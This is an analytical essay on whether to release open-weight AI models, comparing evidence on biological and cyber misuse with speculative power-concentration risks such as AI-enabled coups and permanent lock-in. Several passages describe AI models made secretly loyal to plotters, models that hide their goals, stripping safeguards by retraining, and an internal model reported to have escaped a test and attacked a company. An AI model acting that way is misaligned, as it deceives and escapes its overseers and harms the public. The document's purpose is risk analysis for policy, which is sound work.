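An attacker can choose between a released model, a hosted one with safeguards, an older open model and no model at all. There is little direct evidence about what attackers would choose, but the choice depends a good deal on how well the safeguards on hosted models work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with mid-2025 models in which 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses despite the safeguards. If that is typical, an attacker at the time had little need for open weights. Companies have since tried to strengthen their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models in 2025 with extra protections because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. As safeguards on closed models improve, an attacker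 gains more from a model without them, which raises the marginal risk of publishing an open one.

Cost might put some attackers off, but they can avoid part of the expense. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced attackers because running and retraining the largest models takes so much computing power and skill. (Z.ai, which publishes the open-weight GLM models, co-developed the framework.) The chips needed to run the full DeepSeek v3 in early 2025 cost $256,000, more than the $10,000 to $100,000 that Righetti's experts thought a laboratory would cost, but people can rent chips by the hour. Only one person has to do the retraining, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already retrained thousands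 of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. An attacker can download one of those.

Whether the cost of an attack matters depends on the attacker, and evaluators often don't say whom they have in mind. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that they specify the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. Without that, nobody can use a test result to estimate the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that doubles the success rate of undergraduates may not help a state laboratory at all, and the two groups differ greatly in size.

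### From good answers to finished work

The best evidence on how much models raise the chance of success comes from controlled trials, in which researchers give some people a model and compare them with people who have only the internet. Zhang and colleagues ran one such trial entirely on computers. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest ones. Ten novices without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without models, while 47 with science backgrounds each worked under only one condition. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets had scores from experts who had only the internet, and novices with models beat those experts on three.

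The ability to answer hard questions about biology doesn't guarantee the ability to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in summer 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to work with the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a model.

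Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). Models may have helped with some of the work, since people with them did better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

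So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A standard calculation from the raw counts gives a range for the effect on completing the core tasks, from a drop of ten percentage points to a gain of seven. Righetti's coaching scenario requires a gain of ten points, which suggests that mid-2025 models fell short of it. The comparison is inexact because Righetti's scenario involves a complete influenza protocol over three months, and a determined attacker might continue for longer.

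Relying on the computer trial alone would put roughly a fourfold improvement into the chain, while relying on the laboratory trial would put in something between no change and slightly more than a doubling. The laboratory figure is more relevant to an attack that requires laboratory work, but it measures the benefit of models that are now well over a year old. In December 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described models that outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. The 2025 laboratory result shows that such scores can overstate practical help, but only another laboratory trial could show by how much for a newer model.

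### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can account for the whole chain, including things nobody has measured. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert raised this to 1.5% when asked to assume that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

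Most participants thought that AI would not reach that level until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was already five times their baseline.

A later survey suggests that forecasters didn't follow that logic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the laboratory trial before they knew its results. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, although this question also covered outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. The panel was different, so individual forecasters may not have changed their minds. But either forecasters had come to see the virology test as a weaker warning sign, or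 people are bad at predicting how much new information will change their forecasts. Both are reasons for caution about forecasts of what the risk will be if AI gains a particular ability.

The same panel badly overestimated the laboratory results. The median forecast was that 12% of people would finish the core tasks without a model and 27% with one. Virologists overestimated most, forecasting 30% and 40%, while superforecasters forecast 8% and 16%. After learning the actual results, 65 of the 77 panelists estimated the risk of an outbreak again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

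Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first round, a quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold spread. Forecasters did agree that the skill of novices is only one factor in the risk. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with a model and 5% without, the median forecast roughly doubled, to 0.7%. The risk rose less than the fivefold gain in laboratory success because an attacker must also want to cause harm, avoid detection and choose a virus that spreads.

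These estimates are less independent than they look. Righetti drew on the institute's 2025 survey and co-authored the laboratory trial, and Parry and colleagues surveyed people about that trial. Several estimates of a few tenths of a percent would be more convincing if they came from groups that didn't share data or authors.

In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and at 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. One was a requirement that leading models stay closed and resist jailbreaks, and the other was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate applies to both together, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction would remain if the weights were public and only the DNA checks were in place.

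### Retraining an open model to do harm

The developer of an open model has to consider not only what it does at release but also what others could turn it into. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find this out by retraining the model for harmful uses and testing the result. James Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b, the larger version, scored 1.2 percentage points below the closed o3 model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add some new biological capability, and went ahead. Casper and colleagues put downloads at more than 3 million a month.

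How alarming this is depends on the baseline, because gpt-oss added little compared with other open models but a lot compared with a world in which no open model came near o3, which had just matched the virologists. The test also measured answers to questions, and the laboratory trial has since shown that these don't reliably predict what novices can do.

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but OpenAI found its own filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Since no safeguard survives enough retraining, Casper and colleagues think the realistic aim is to make that retraining expensive.

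Retraining tests have a more basic limit, which is that somebody with more time, better data or a cleverer method may make a model dangerous even if OpenAI's staff fail to. If the staff succeed, others probably can too. The result of such a test is therefore best read as a minimum for the third link in the chain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tests under malicious retraining but says it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

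The clearest tests of open models in 2026 concern cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* estimates that open models lag the frontier by four to seven months, based on tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. The laboratory trial with closed models is still a better guide to biological misuse than any cyber score.

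### A head start of months

Other measurements of the lag between open and closed models differ slightly. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a broad set of tests to put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In May, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January on its general index of ability. The most recent figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for cyber skills and puts GLM-5.3, the best open model on that measure in October 2026, six to seven months behind. The newsletter Interconnects suggested three to five months after the release of Kimi K3. Nearly all of these estimates fall within a range of roughly four to eight months.

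Withholding a model prevents harm only during the lag before an open equivalent appears. The most harm a single developer can prevent is therefore the yearly harm from having that ability publicly available, multiplied by the lag in years. If publishing a model caused all of Righetti's difference of 12,000 deaths a year between the baseline and the coaching scenario, and the lag were six months, withholding the model would save 6,000 lives in expectation. If existing models already provided half of that help, it would save 3,000.

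Withholding every new model for six months keeps attackers six months behind where they would otherwise be, but they still reach each level of ability eventually. The benefit can grow over time, because a six-month delay matters more when models are more dangerous.

The limit can fail in three ways. Rivals may catch up more slowly if they can't train on the withheld model's answers. The published lags compare open models with closed models that companies have released, so a company withholding a model much stronger than any on sale could have a longer lead. The limit also depends on other developers continuing to publish. If a government or an agreement among developers stopped all of them from publishing, the delay could last for years, which makes a collective restriction worth much more per model than one company's restraint.

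For a company that already publishes its weights, the right comparison is usually the next-best open model. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed similarly in AISI's tests, so if either company had withheld its model, cyberattackers could have used the other model.

### Patches and vaccines

Cyberattacks and biological attacks need separate estimates because they differ in how often they are attempted, how easily a model's help can be measured, and how many people they could kill. Criminals attack computers every day, so analysts can count attempts. Testers can also run a model on a simulated network and see how far it gets without human help. The damage is usually financial, and it is unclear how often even a severe attack on hospitals or power grids would kill as many people as a pandemic. Attempts to cause an epidemic with an engineered pathogen are very rare, and a model's help with one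 is hard to measure, but the death toll could run into the millions.

Defence differs just as much. A software company can sometimes write a fix within days and send it to every customer at once, and defenders can use the same model as attackers to find the same flaws. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can run open models on their own machines, adapt them and rely less on a few closed providers. This is the main reason to think wide access might make computers safer.

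James Zhang doubts that AI will help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while defenders have to guard against all of them and can't yet trust AI tools enough to give them control of the most important systems. He cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. Many organisations are also slow to install fixes. A developer can give defenders a strong model months before attackers get an equivalent, but that lag is shrinking, which leaves defenders less time to use the model. AISI has also warned about this, according to The Decoder.

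Early access helps defenders less in biology than in software. Even if they learned that a model could help someone build a pathogen, they would still need time to develop and distribute a vaccine. The first Covid vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and most of the world waited longer. Defenders would also have to guess which pathogen to prepare for. Unlike software attackers, biological attackers need physical materials, which suppliers can refuse to sell. But Righetti found in 2025 that official guidelines on screening DNA orders were not legally binding and that companies applied them unevenly.

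The same lag can therefore prevent very different amounts of harm. Suppose a model can find a set of serious software flaws, and defenders with early access need four months to repair them. A six-month lag would prevent nearly all the harm from those flaws. But if a model can help people build a virus, and reliable screening and faster vaccines are five years away, a six-month lag removes only about a tenth of the period of danger. A developer worried mainly about cyberattacks therefore has good reason to give defenders the model first and publish it later, but for biology the same schedule would leave most of the risk in place at publication.

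## What can be estimated about power concentration

Analysts can roughly estimate how many deaths withholding a model for six months would prevent. Withholding it may also leave more power with whoever holds the model. Splitting this effect into steps shows what analysts would need to measure to estimate it, and they have measured little of it so far.

### The change a release makes

A release decision first changes the gap in ability between the developer and everyone else. Whoever is ahead gains leverage, because they can do more research, break into more systems or plan better political campaigns than their opponents. They might use that leverage to seize a government, or to become so rich that no government can restrain them. Finally, they might make their position irreversible.

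Suppose that if a developer withholds a model, there is a 5% chance that somebody gains a decisive lead, a 10% chance that they would use it to seize power, and a 20% chance that their rule would then be permanent. The risk of a permanent dictatorship is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 10 in 10,000. If publishing the weights cuts the chance of a decisive lead to 4.5%, the risk falls to 9 in 10,000. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a release decision should be based on the reduction in risk, which here is 1 in 10,000. Crediting publication with removing the whole risk would overstate its benefit tenfold. This mistake is easy to make because most writing on power concentration is about the total risk.

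The gap in ability is the easiest link to measure, because several groups already track how many months open models lag behind closed ones. But a developer that publishes one model while using its successor internally gives up only part of its lead.

The leverage gained from a month's lead also varies. If AI systems took over AI research and made it ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. 80,000 Hours thinks rivals might start a similar acceleration a few months later, and whether they caught up would depend on how far behind they began and how large the leader's first jump was. The acceleration might also fizzle out, leaving the leader only months ahead.

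Even a large lead is not yet a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. It also notes that spreading powerful abilities widely is not necessarily safe either.

A company with a monopoly on the best AI could perhaps grow much faster than everyone else and come to dominate the world economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a leader might make a temporary advantage permanent by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited. But according to 80,000 Hours, no company today earns as much as 1% of world output, and no country earns more than a quarter. A company that started with 1% and grew by 50% a year, while the rest of the world grew by 3%, would need about twelve years to match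 everyone else combined. It would be hard to keep a monopoly for that long when free models are a few months behind.

### Three risk factors for a coup

A coup would be quicker, but coups have always needed many people, such as a general's soldiers or a president's officials, and any of them can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check. They mean systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, hacking and political strategy. Models were far from that level when the paper appeared, but the gap has since narrowed, at least in hacking. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes Anthropic's best systems in 2026 as cyberweapons that could undermine critical infrastructure.

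One risk factor is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A head of state who is formally commander-in-chief can reasonably ask that military robots follow presidential orders. In a crisis, an army might deploy the robots before anyone has decided how they should respond to an illegal order.

Secret loyalties are harder to detect. If the head of an AI company had replaced most of its researchers with AI, they could tell those systems to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to them. That generation could do the same to its successors, until some of them were running military equipment. Researchers have already built models that hide their goals until they can act on them, although in 2025 this deception was still basic and easy to detect.

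The last factor is exclusive access. If only a few executives or officials had AI that was superhuman at hacking and strategy, they could break into military systems or design weapons in secret. Giving everybody access could let different groups keep one another in check. Davidson and his co-authors expect fewer companies to have access to the best models, because fewer will be able to afford them and governments may merge the companies' projects. They also expect fewer people within each company to have access, because AI will replace the researchers who now need the best models for their work.

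Conspirators wouldn't need to control most of the army to carry out a coup. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that soldiers mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so a coup succeeds once they all expect it to succeed. Plotters seize radio stations to create that expectation. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

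He also thinks a company might find it impossible to get one hidden loyalty into all of a military's AI systems. The military would run hundreds of different systems on hundreds of kinds of equipment, and contractors and security staff would check the designs, if only because they worry about Chinese spies.

### Which of these a release affects

Publishing a model's weights directly reduces exclusive access to it. A developer can also reduce exclusive access by sharing the unpublished model with several parties that can watch one another. Davidson and his co-authors strongly oppose leaving a dangerous ability with a single actor, but how much sharing they recommend depends on the ability.

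| Ability | Who should have it, according to Forethought's paper |
|---|---|
| Military research | Not the public, but several government bodies should oversee it |
| Hacking | People securing critical systems first, and others later |
| AI research | The company's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy and persuasion | The public where possible, and otherwise many independent groups, including all political parties |

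Restricted access can therefore raise or lower the risk of a coup, depending on who the partners are. For example, giving access to ten agencies that answer to the same president spreads power little more than giving it to one.

The effect on secret loyalties is less predictable. Auditors may miss a hidden loyalty because their own AI is much weaker than the company's, and wider access to strong models would help them. Published weights also let outsiders examine a model directly, but the loyalty might be in a model the company didn't publish.

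Publishing a model's weights may increase the risk of power concentration from AI that openly serves a ruler. A developer that hosts its model can refuse to sell to a repressive government, or sell it a version that won't help dismantle a constitution. Once the weights are public, the government can download them and train the model to obey. Davidson thinks rulers in countries like China and Russia are already at least halfway to this kind of coup. But he doubts that refusing to sell would do more than delay them, because he expects China to build its own powerful AI and sell it to other autocracies.

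Much ordinary repression doesn't need a strong model. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems that support authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies. The systems shared features, such as huge merged databases and gaps in oversight, that were not necessarily tied to accurate or advanced AI. Releasing a frontier model would probably change little about such systems.

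### What the record of coups leaves out

*Coups and regimes* reports 491 coup attempts since 1950, 245 of them successful, in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). That is an attempt in about 4% of country-years and a success in about 2%. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which also counts conspiracies, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies.

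A rate of 2% a year would be wrong for the United States because coup attempts are concentrated in some countries. Eleven countries account for almost a third of the 491 attempts, and Bolivia alone had 23. About half of the world's countries have had no coup since 1950, according to LSE's *What Predicts a Coup*. Successful coups are so rare in mature democracies that the record gives little more than an upper limit on their rate. If thirty such countries had gone 75 years without one, a standard statistical rule would still allow a rate of up to 0.13% a year in each country, which is more than 1% a decade.

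The definitions cause a bigger problem. Powell and Thyne, whose dataset is one of the most widely used, define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive. This excludes a president who abolishes elections, because the executive stays in place, and the head of an AI company who seizes power, because that person is outside the state. Those are two of the main cases in the paper on AI-enabled coups. The dataset also counts a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, so its success rate doesn't measure how likely they are to hold it for centuries.

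Davidson considers gradual takeovers by an elected leader more plausible than military coups in established democracies. His main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. Gradual takeovers are harder to count than coups because people disagree about when the last real check on the leader disappeared.

The record is more useful for showing what raises the risk. The LSE research, which covers 150 countries over four decades, finds that rapid political and economic changes predict coups better than long-run conditions do. If AI destroyed many jobs quickly, the risk of a conventional coup might rise, and a wide release of strong models could speed up those losses. This would count against release, although dispersing power is usually an argument for it.

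### Who has given a probability

When AXRP host Daniel Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was, Davidson said 10%, with no end date, and called the number "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that only a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that nobody would effectively check their chief executives. He thought the next two steps were less likely, giving about a 40% chance that someone would decide to do something outrageous, such as building in a secret loyalty, and about a 40% chance that it would then work. Multiplying those two chances gives 16%, and uncertainty about the earlier steps lowers the figure towards 10%. While explaining this, Davidson began to think the answer should be higher, because the coup could come from a company or from a head of state, and the two chances add up.

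*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study that asked a less precise question. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 risks over three rounds. On average, they gave "power centralization" a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic steps against it. They also gave weapons and cyberattacks a more than 10% chance.

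This survey is rare in putting both dangers on the same scale, but the scale is very coarse. It counted harm as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or something like global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. An expert who expected an AI monopoly to cost the world more than $100 billion, but expected no dictatorship, could have given the same answer as one who expected a dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also stress that the percentages summarise experts' beliefs, not real-world frequencies.

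The Delphi panel's figure for weapons depends heavily on the question's wording. It is at least six times as high as the biosecurity forecasters' estimate for a human-caused epidemic, which is 0.3% for 2028 and would come to about 1.5% over five years. Part of the difference must come from the panel's inclusion of cyberattacks, which can do $100 billion in damage without killing anyone. The panel's two answers of "more than 10%" are therefore weak grounds for concluding that misuse and power concentration are about equally dangerous.

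80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems and calls some of the mechanisms behind it "decently likely", but gives no probability. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much releasing or withholding a particular model would change the risk. If Davidson's 10% estimate were right and one release cut the risk by a hundredth, to 9.9%, the benefit would be 0.1 percentage points. However, the hundredth is a guess, and some releases might increase the risk.

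### Could a regime last for ever?

How long a dictatorship lasts can matter more than whether it begins. On the earlier figures for a harsh regime, a permanent dictatorship does about 200 times as much harm over ten thousand years as one that ends after fifty. A 1% chance that a fifty-year dictatorship becomes permanent would therefore triple its expected harm.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that permanence could become technically possible. Past regimes changed partly because rulers died and their successors wanted different things. A computer can store many copies of a detailed record of someone's values and correct any errors in them. AI systems could then run an institution according to that record. Comparing each new system with the original would prevent the drift in goals that occurs when one official succeeds another. If the institution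 also had enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger, they think it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Each step seems reasonable, but the argument assumes that developers can make AI reliably pursue a chosen goal and that the institution starts with overwhelming power. It also concerns what is feasible, so it gives no estimate of how likely the last link in the chain is. A ruler might not want to make their present opinions permanent, or might write them down badly.

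Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists this claim among the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

We can't tell from history whether a dictatorship that relied on AI would be permanent. Every past regime has ended or changed, but this is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because many ended through death, disputed succession, mutiny or foreign invasion. AI officials that worked as intended wouldn't die or mutiny, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Dictatorships may also fall behind because they make worse economic decisions. Davidson suggests that a ruler could avoid this by keeping competitive markets while loyal AI made the important choices, though he says he hasn't thought much about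 whether this would work. Estimates of 1% and 30% for the chance of permanence are both defensible, and the expected harm differs between them by a factor of about twenty.

### Do open weights disperse power?

The case for dispersal starts from the cost of training a leading model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts at hundreds of millions of dollars. Publishing the weights lets people without that much money study the model and build on it. Tse and colleagues add that this gives more people, including those outside the leading companies, meaningful influence over how AI is developed and governed. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to any system in which a few companies decide who gets access, however well they mean, because "good intentions are not a governance system".

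Konwinski also observes that computing power on the scale of the leading companies is increasingly scarce, and that universities can hardly get any. This weakens the case for open weights as a remedy for power concentration, because a university that downloads a model still lacks that computing power.

Assume that an actor's influence depends on how much AI work it can do, which is its share of the world's chips multiplied by the quality of its model, measured as work per chip. Suppose one developer is deciding whether to publish a model that does twice as much work per chip as anyone else's.

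| Who owns the chips | Largest share of AI work before publication | Largest share after publication |
|---|---|---|
| The developer owns half | Developer, 67% | Developer, 50% |
| The developer owns a tenth and a cloud company owns half | Cloud company, 45% | Cloud company, 50% |

Publication gives everyone a model of the same quality, so each actor's share of the AI work then equals its share of the chips. Power disperses if the developer owns the most chips, but if another company or a government owns more, publication helps that owner most.

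A letter on Microsoft's website (Microsoft, 2026) argues that open-weight AI can strengthen competition. That may be true, but Microsoft has a commercial interest in the argument because it is one of the largest owners of data centres, and free models give customers another reason to rent them. The letter also says that open weights will extend American technological leadership, so it more plausibly supports spreading power among companies than among countries.

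The calculation leaves out uses that need little computing power. For example, a good free model might greatly help auditors looking for a hidden loyalty or journalists investigating a conspiracy. Davidson and his co-authors want abilities in strategy and persuasion to be public wherever possible, but they also want rules against misuse in case a few actors own the computing power needed to get the best results.

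Free models may also limit what a dominant country could do to others. Davidson argues that competition among American companies to sell AI abroad drives its price down, but a dictator could order them all to charge the most foreigners could pay. A free model nearly as good as the American ones would cap that price, at least for countries with chips to run it.

The other challenge to dispersal is that governments may take control of AI. Leicht expects this to happen as its dangers become visible, just as states have taken control of other technologies that threatened their monopoly on violence. Developers can offer only probabilistic assurances, such as that a model will probably have few jailbreaks, and Leicht thinks those won't satisfy an intelligence official or an alarmed politician. He lists several American interventions in 2026, including the export controls on Fable 5 and requests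 that delayed releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials often partly reverse such measures but usually keep some part of them.

On this view, publishing a dangerous model could concentrate power. In the invented example above, publication reduced the chance of a decisive lead by half a percentage point. Suppose it also adds a 2% chance of a visible disaster, and such a disaster makes it 25 percentage points more likely that a government takes over the leading companies and gains a decisive lead. That raises the chance of a decisive lead by half a percentage point, which cancels the benefit. Leicht also thinks government control could last, because a state with the best AI could use it to monitor chips and watch anyone trying to catch up.

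The argument doesn't clearly favour withholding, though. Leicht notes that the alarming incidents so far have come from closed models, including an internal OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. Withholding also keeps the best AI in a few companies, and a government can take over those companies much more easily than it can recall millions of downloads. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

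Governments don't always succeed in controlling a technology, either. The US government failed to keep strong encryption from the public in the "Crypto Wars", which Leicht cites as the clearest exception. Leicht thinks AI is easier to control because it depends on large data centres and expensive chips. That seems right for training the strongest models, but less so for running models that are already public. His evidence comes mostly from one government over a few months, so it is much stronger evidence that the reaction is real than of how large it is.

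### How the better-measured harm can win

Estimates of catastrophic misuse are poor, but they rest on more evidence than estimates of power concentration at nearly every step.

| Step | Catastrophic misuse with biology | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 13 to 130 cases, depending on the definition | 491 coup attempts, none with advanced AI |
| What a model adds | A laboratory trial with 153 people | No comparable trial |
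| Damage if it happens | Natural epidemics | Past dictatorships, none of them permanent |
| Effect of one release | Attackers gain an ability some months earlier | Uncertain even in direction |

The record of past attempts is better for coups than for misuse, but it helps surprisingly little in estimating the risk. The forecasts also differ in quality. Biosecurity forecasters answered questions about a specified number of deaths in a specified year. Davidson gave a rough personal figure in conversation, and the Delphi panel judged a category that combines deaths, financial loss and lost freedom.

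This difference alone can determine whether a model should be released. On Righetti's figures, withholding a model for six months could save up to 6,000 lives in expectation. If the developer judges a permanent dictatorship to be as bad as 100 million deaths, withholding does more harm than good if it raises the chance of such a dictatorship by more than 0.006 percentage points, or six in 100,000. No coup dataset or survey could detect a change that small.

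An analyst who reports only what the evidence supports will therefore record 6,000 lives saved by withholding the model and leave the harm from power concentration blank. Readers will probably treat the blank as zero and conclude that the model should be withheld. They would reach the same conclusion whether withholding actually raised the risk of dictatorship by six in a million or six in a thousand, although in the second case the expected harm would be a hundred times the benefit.

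Filling the blank with a guess creates the opposite problem. Someone who wants to publish the model can suggest that withholding it raises the risk of dictatorship by 0.1 percentage points. At the same exchange rate, that equals 100,000 deaths, far more than the 6,000. Nobody could show that the guess was wrong, and in a table it would look as solid as the 6,000, even though it rests on almost nothing and the 6,000 is based on plots, trials and epidemics. Reporting the six in 100,000 and asking whether the actual change in risk is likely to be larger is more honest, because it at least shows the reader where the decision depends on judgment.

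The way developers test models can strengthen the bias. A company can test a model's knowledge of virology in the weeks before a release and compare the score with a threshold. It has no similar test for whether the release would make a coup more likely, so a policy built around test results will mainly address misuse. But some of the missing facts would be fairly easy to collect. Davidson and his co-authors want companies to disclose what their internal models can do, who uses them and with how much computing power. Those disclosures would show how far ahead a company was and how few people controlled its internal models, though they wouldn't give a probability of dictatorship.

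## Expected value: multiplying probabilities by losses

Under the expected-value rule, a developer lists what might happen under each option, multiplies each loss by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the lowest total. That total is the option's expected loss. Since deaths and lost freedom come in different units, the sum needs an explicit exchange rate:

Expected loss = Σ p × (D + r × C)

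Here p is the probability of an outcome, D is the number of deaths from misuse in it, and C is the amount of power concentration in it. One unit of C could be a permanent worldwide dictatorship. The exchange rate r is the number of deaths that would be as bad as one unit of C, and Σ means summing over all possible outcomes.

Only the differences between options matter. Suppose publishing a model's weights raises the chance of an attack that kills five million people by 0.2 percentage points and lowers the chance of such a dictatorship by 0.02 percentage points. The added attack risk amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. At an exchange rate of 100 million deaths per dictatorship, the reduced dictatorship risk is equivalent to preventing 20,000 deaths, so the developer should publish. At 40 million, it is equivalent to preventing only 8,000, so the developer should withhold the weights.

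### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) applied this reasoning to a real decision. Anthropic had just said it couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons such as engineered viruses. Greenblatt asked whether it would be bad for companies to publish the weights of models with that ability.

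Greenblatt estimated that such models would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody published one and hosted models had good safeguards. Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He put COVID's death toll at about 30 million and the added chance of such a pandemic at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year.

These two figures don't multiply to 100,000. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths. To get to 100,000, either the chance has to be about 0.33%, which stretches "somewhat more", or the average pandemic has to kill 100 million people. Greenblatt does give reasons to expect an average above COVID's toll. A few extreme pandemics account for much of the average, and one well-publicised attack might inspire imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States. But he doesn't show how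 he got from one figure to the other, so the 100,000 is best read as a rounded judgment that could easily be wrong by a factor of three. (Righetti's estimate, which implies a mean above 50,000, falls between the two.)

Greenblatt then values each death at $1 million to $10 million, a range meant to include the wider economic damage of a pandemic. That gives a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset this, open weights would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% more than the same models would as hosted services, which Greenblatt doubts they would do. The comparison with hosted services matters because most users could get most of the benefit without downloading the weights.

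On those terms alone, publishing would do more harm than good. Greenblatt still thinks the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because open weights reduce larger risks later. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people. Since 20% of eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, open weights would save 100,000 lives if they reduced that total by just one part in 16,000.

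Open models might help in two ways. Safety researchers outside the companies can retrain an open model however they like, examine its inner workings and study a version that refuses nothing. Open models also let the public see what AI can do. But outsiders may also use the weights to make AI more capable in general, which Greenblatt thinks is probably bad. He doesn't try to fully justify the net effect, and he says the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models.

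Power concentration plays little part in Greenblatt's argument. He mentions coups once, as an example of another risk that public awareness might reduce. He weighs the 100,000 deaths a year mainly against the risk of AI escaping human control, so anyone who cites him as showing that dispersing power is worth those deaths has misread him. Someone who is confident that developers will make AI obedient should discount most of what Greenblatt sets against the deaths, but has more reason to worry about who gives the AI its orders.

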